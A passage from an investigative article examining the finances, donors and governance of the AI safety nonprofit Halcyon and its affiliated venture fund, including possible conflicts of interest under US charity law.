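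The $185,000 is only a minimum for Halcyon's grantmaking, so its grants may have exceeded 11% of its budget. Form 990 names organisations that received more than $5,000, but it reports grants to individuals only as totals, without names. Career transition grants would normally appear in those totals, so a site that lists only named recipients would miss them. For Halcyon House, Grantable reports $228,000 in grants with no itemised list. But some of Halcyon's remaining million must have gone on retreats, travel and perhaps other staff.

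Halcyon spent $141,458 in 2023, half of it on McCormick's pay, which left about $70,000 for everything else, including grants. Goodfire founders Ho and Balsam left their jobs that year, so the corporation must have given them modest career transition grants or paid most of the money in 2024, unless the grants came from another source.

Investments wouldn't appear under expenses either, because buying shares exchanges one asset for another. If the nonprofit bought the stake in Goodfire in August 2024, the stake should be on its balance sheet. Halcyon's investment income in 2024 was $89,708, or 2.6% of its average assets. That is about half the rate a money-market fund paid that year, so some of its assets were probably earning nothing. Those assets could be startup shares, but they could also be donations that hadn't arrived yet or cash in an ordinary bank account.

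The named recipients may not be the projects Halcyon meant to support. Charities often accept money on behalf of projects that have no tax exemption of their own. According to the grant list of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a major funder of AI safety, the Center for New Data received money in 2026 for a project called Poseidon Research, and Manifold for Charity received money in 2024 for Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects. Kidd is also a "regrantor" at Manifund, someone who recommends how to spend part of its money. Such overlaps are common in a small field, and his undated list doesn't show whether he held either role when Halcyon made its grant.

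### Who funds Halcyon?

Public charities report their large donors to the IRS but can remove the names from the public copy, so outsiders have to check the donors' own records. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends grants for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and other donors to make. Its list for the rounds from 2021 to 2026 includes many AI safety organisations, but not Halcyon. Lucidodata lists no donors either.

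McCormick's online CV lists a grant he received in 2023–2024 "to explore new models of entrepreneurial philanthropy", without naming the funder. This may be his Emergent Ventures award of December 2022, which was described in very similar terms. The CV presents it as a grant to McCormick rather than to the corporation. If Halcyon started operating in the autumn of 2023, it took in more than $2 million within a few months, which suggests a few large donors rather than many small ones. That could make the public support test harder to pass, unless much of the money came from other public charities, whose gifts usually count in full.

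### How the fund fits in

McCormick added the fund to back companies that might solve part of the problem. He told The Delphi Podcast that the fund came "much later" than the nonprofit. Shaughnessy remarked that most people make money from a fund first and start a nonprofit afterwards, and McCormick agreed that Halcyon had done the reverse.

He compared the nonprofit to the fund's "platform team", the group at a venture firm that helps companies after the firm has invested, for example by finding them staff and customers. In his view, the contacts the nonprofit had already built up serve the same purpose for Halcyon Ventures.

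The nonprofit and Halcyon Ventures are legally separate. FINTRX's *HALCYON VENTURES*, an entry in a database of investment firms, describes a limited liability company in Santa Monica that sponsors and manages pooled investment funds. It names McCormick as managing member, which normally means that he controls the company. Other people, or the nonprofit, could still be entitled to some of the profits. The entry doesn't show how the members divide profits or how much money the firm manages.

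FINTRX lists no registration year for Halcyon Ventures with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US investment firms. Firms that advise only venture capital funds don't have to register, so this isn't suspicious. Many still have to file short reports, which can show how much they manage. One unrelated firm that used this exemption reported managing $425 million, according to an SEC enforcement order against it. A similar report from Halcyon Ventures would be the best evidence of its size, but FINTRX lists the firm as "unclassified", while it labels several neighbouring firms as exempt firms that report.

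Investment databases often confuse the two bodies, as they did with the Asymmetric Security round, and McCormick's description on Founder Lodge, "We're a nonprofit and VC firm", doesn't make the difference clear. The distinction affects who profits, since a gain on the nonprofit's shares would belong to the charity, while a gain on the fund's shares would go mainly to its private investors and managers.

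### Can a charity help its founder's fund?

Suppose the nonprofit spends $100,000 of donations on a career grant, a retreat and introductions for someone who then starts a company. The fund buys 2% of the company for $200,000. Years later the company is worth $500 million, and sales of new shares have reduced the fund's stake to 1%, or $5 million. Fund managers commonly keep a fifth of the profits, which would be almost $1 million if the fund's other investments broke even. The fund's investors would get the rest. The nonprofit would get nothing unless it owned part of the company or had a share in the fund's profits. These numbers are invented, and Halcyon's terms may be quite different.

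An incentive like this could affect decisions even if everyone acted in good faith. A founder who is unsure whether to start a nonprofit or a company might get more encouragement to start the company. If two startups wanted the same introduction, the one in the fund's portfolio might get it. Such situations must arise fairly often, since a sizeable share of the fund's investments began with the nonprofit's work on career changes. MATS fellows might also recruit for companies in which the fund owns shares.

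US law lets private people gain financially from charitable work, within limits. One rule allows a charity's insiders to take reasonable pay but no share of its earnings. An insider who gets more than fair value from a public charity must return the excess and pay a 25% tax on it. In serious cases, the charity can lose its tax exemption.

A broader rule requires that benefits to any private party, including outsiders, be incidental to the charitable purpose. In a 1989 case, American Campaign Academy, the US Tax Court denied an exemption to a school for political campaign workers because nearly all its known graduates went to work for Republicans. The court found that the training, though real education, served one party's private interests too much. Halcyon differs from the school in important ways, since it supports nonprofits as well as companies, and those companies can raise money from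 any investor. It would resemble the school more if the nonprofit gave most of its help to companies that the fund owned.

The usual safeguard is for board members with no stake in a deal to approve it, after checking that the price is fair and recording their reasons. The IRS then presumes that the terms are reasonable unless it has evidence against them. At Halcyon in 2024, this would have fallen to Henderson and Liket. Form 990 also asks how many board members are independent and whether the charity has a written policy on conflicts of interest. Organisations must report loans, grants and business dealings with insiders, and with businesses that insiders control, on an attachment called Schedule L, according to ProPublica's entry on an unrelated charity, *Pacific Neuroscience Institute Foundation*.

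Schedule L for 2025 could therefore show whether the nonprofit paid any of the fund's costs or sold shares to it. It would be less useful for checking the platform work, because introductions and reputation have no price and wouldn't count as transactions. When Shaughnessy asked why Halcyon had both a nonprofit and a fund, McCormick explained what each contributes but not how they divide staff time, costs or profits. Nothing in the published figures suggests that Halcyon has broken any of these rules.

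Halcyon could have avoided most of the conflict by letting the nonprofit make all the investments, so that any profit went back into charitable work. But the nonprofit had only $3.3 million at the end of 2024, and a single investment of $500,000 would have used 15% of it. A separate fund can raise far more, including from people who would never donate, and its investors bear the losses when a startup fails. These are good reasons to have a fund, but they don't explain why the nonprofit should go without a share of the profits. A share would return some of the value that donors helped to create, but it would also give the nonprofit a financial reason to favour the fund's companies.
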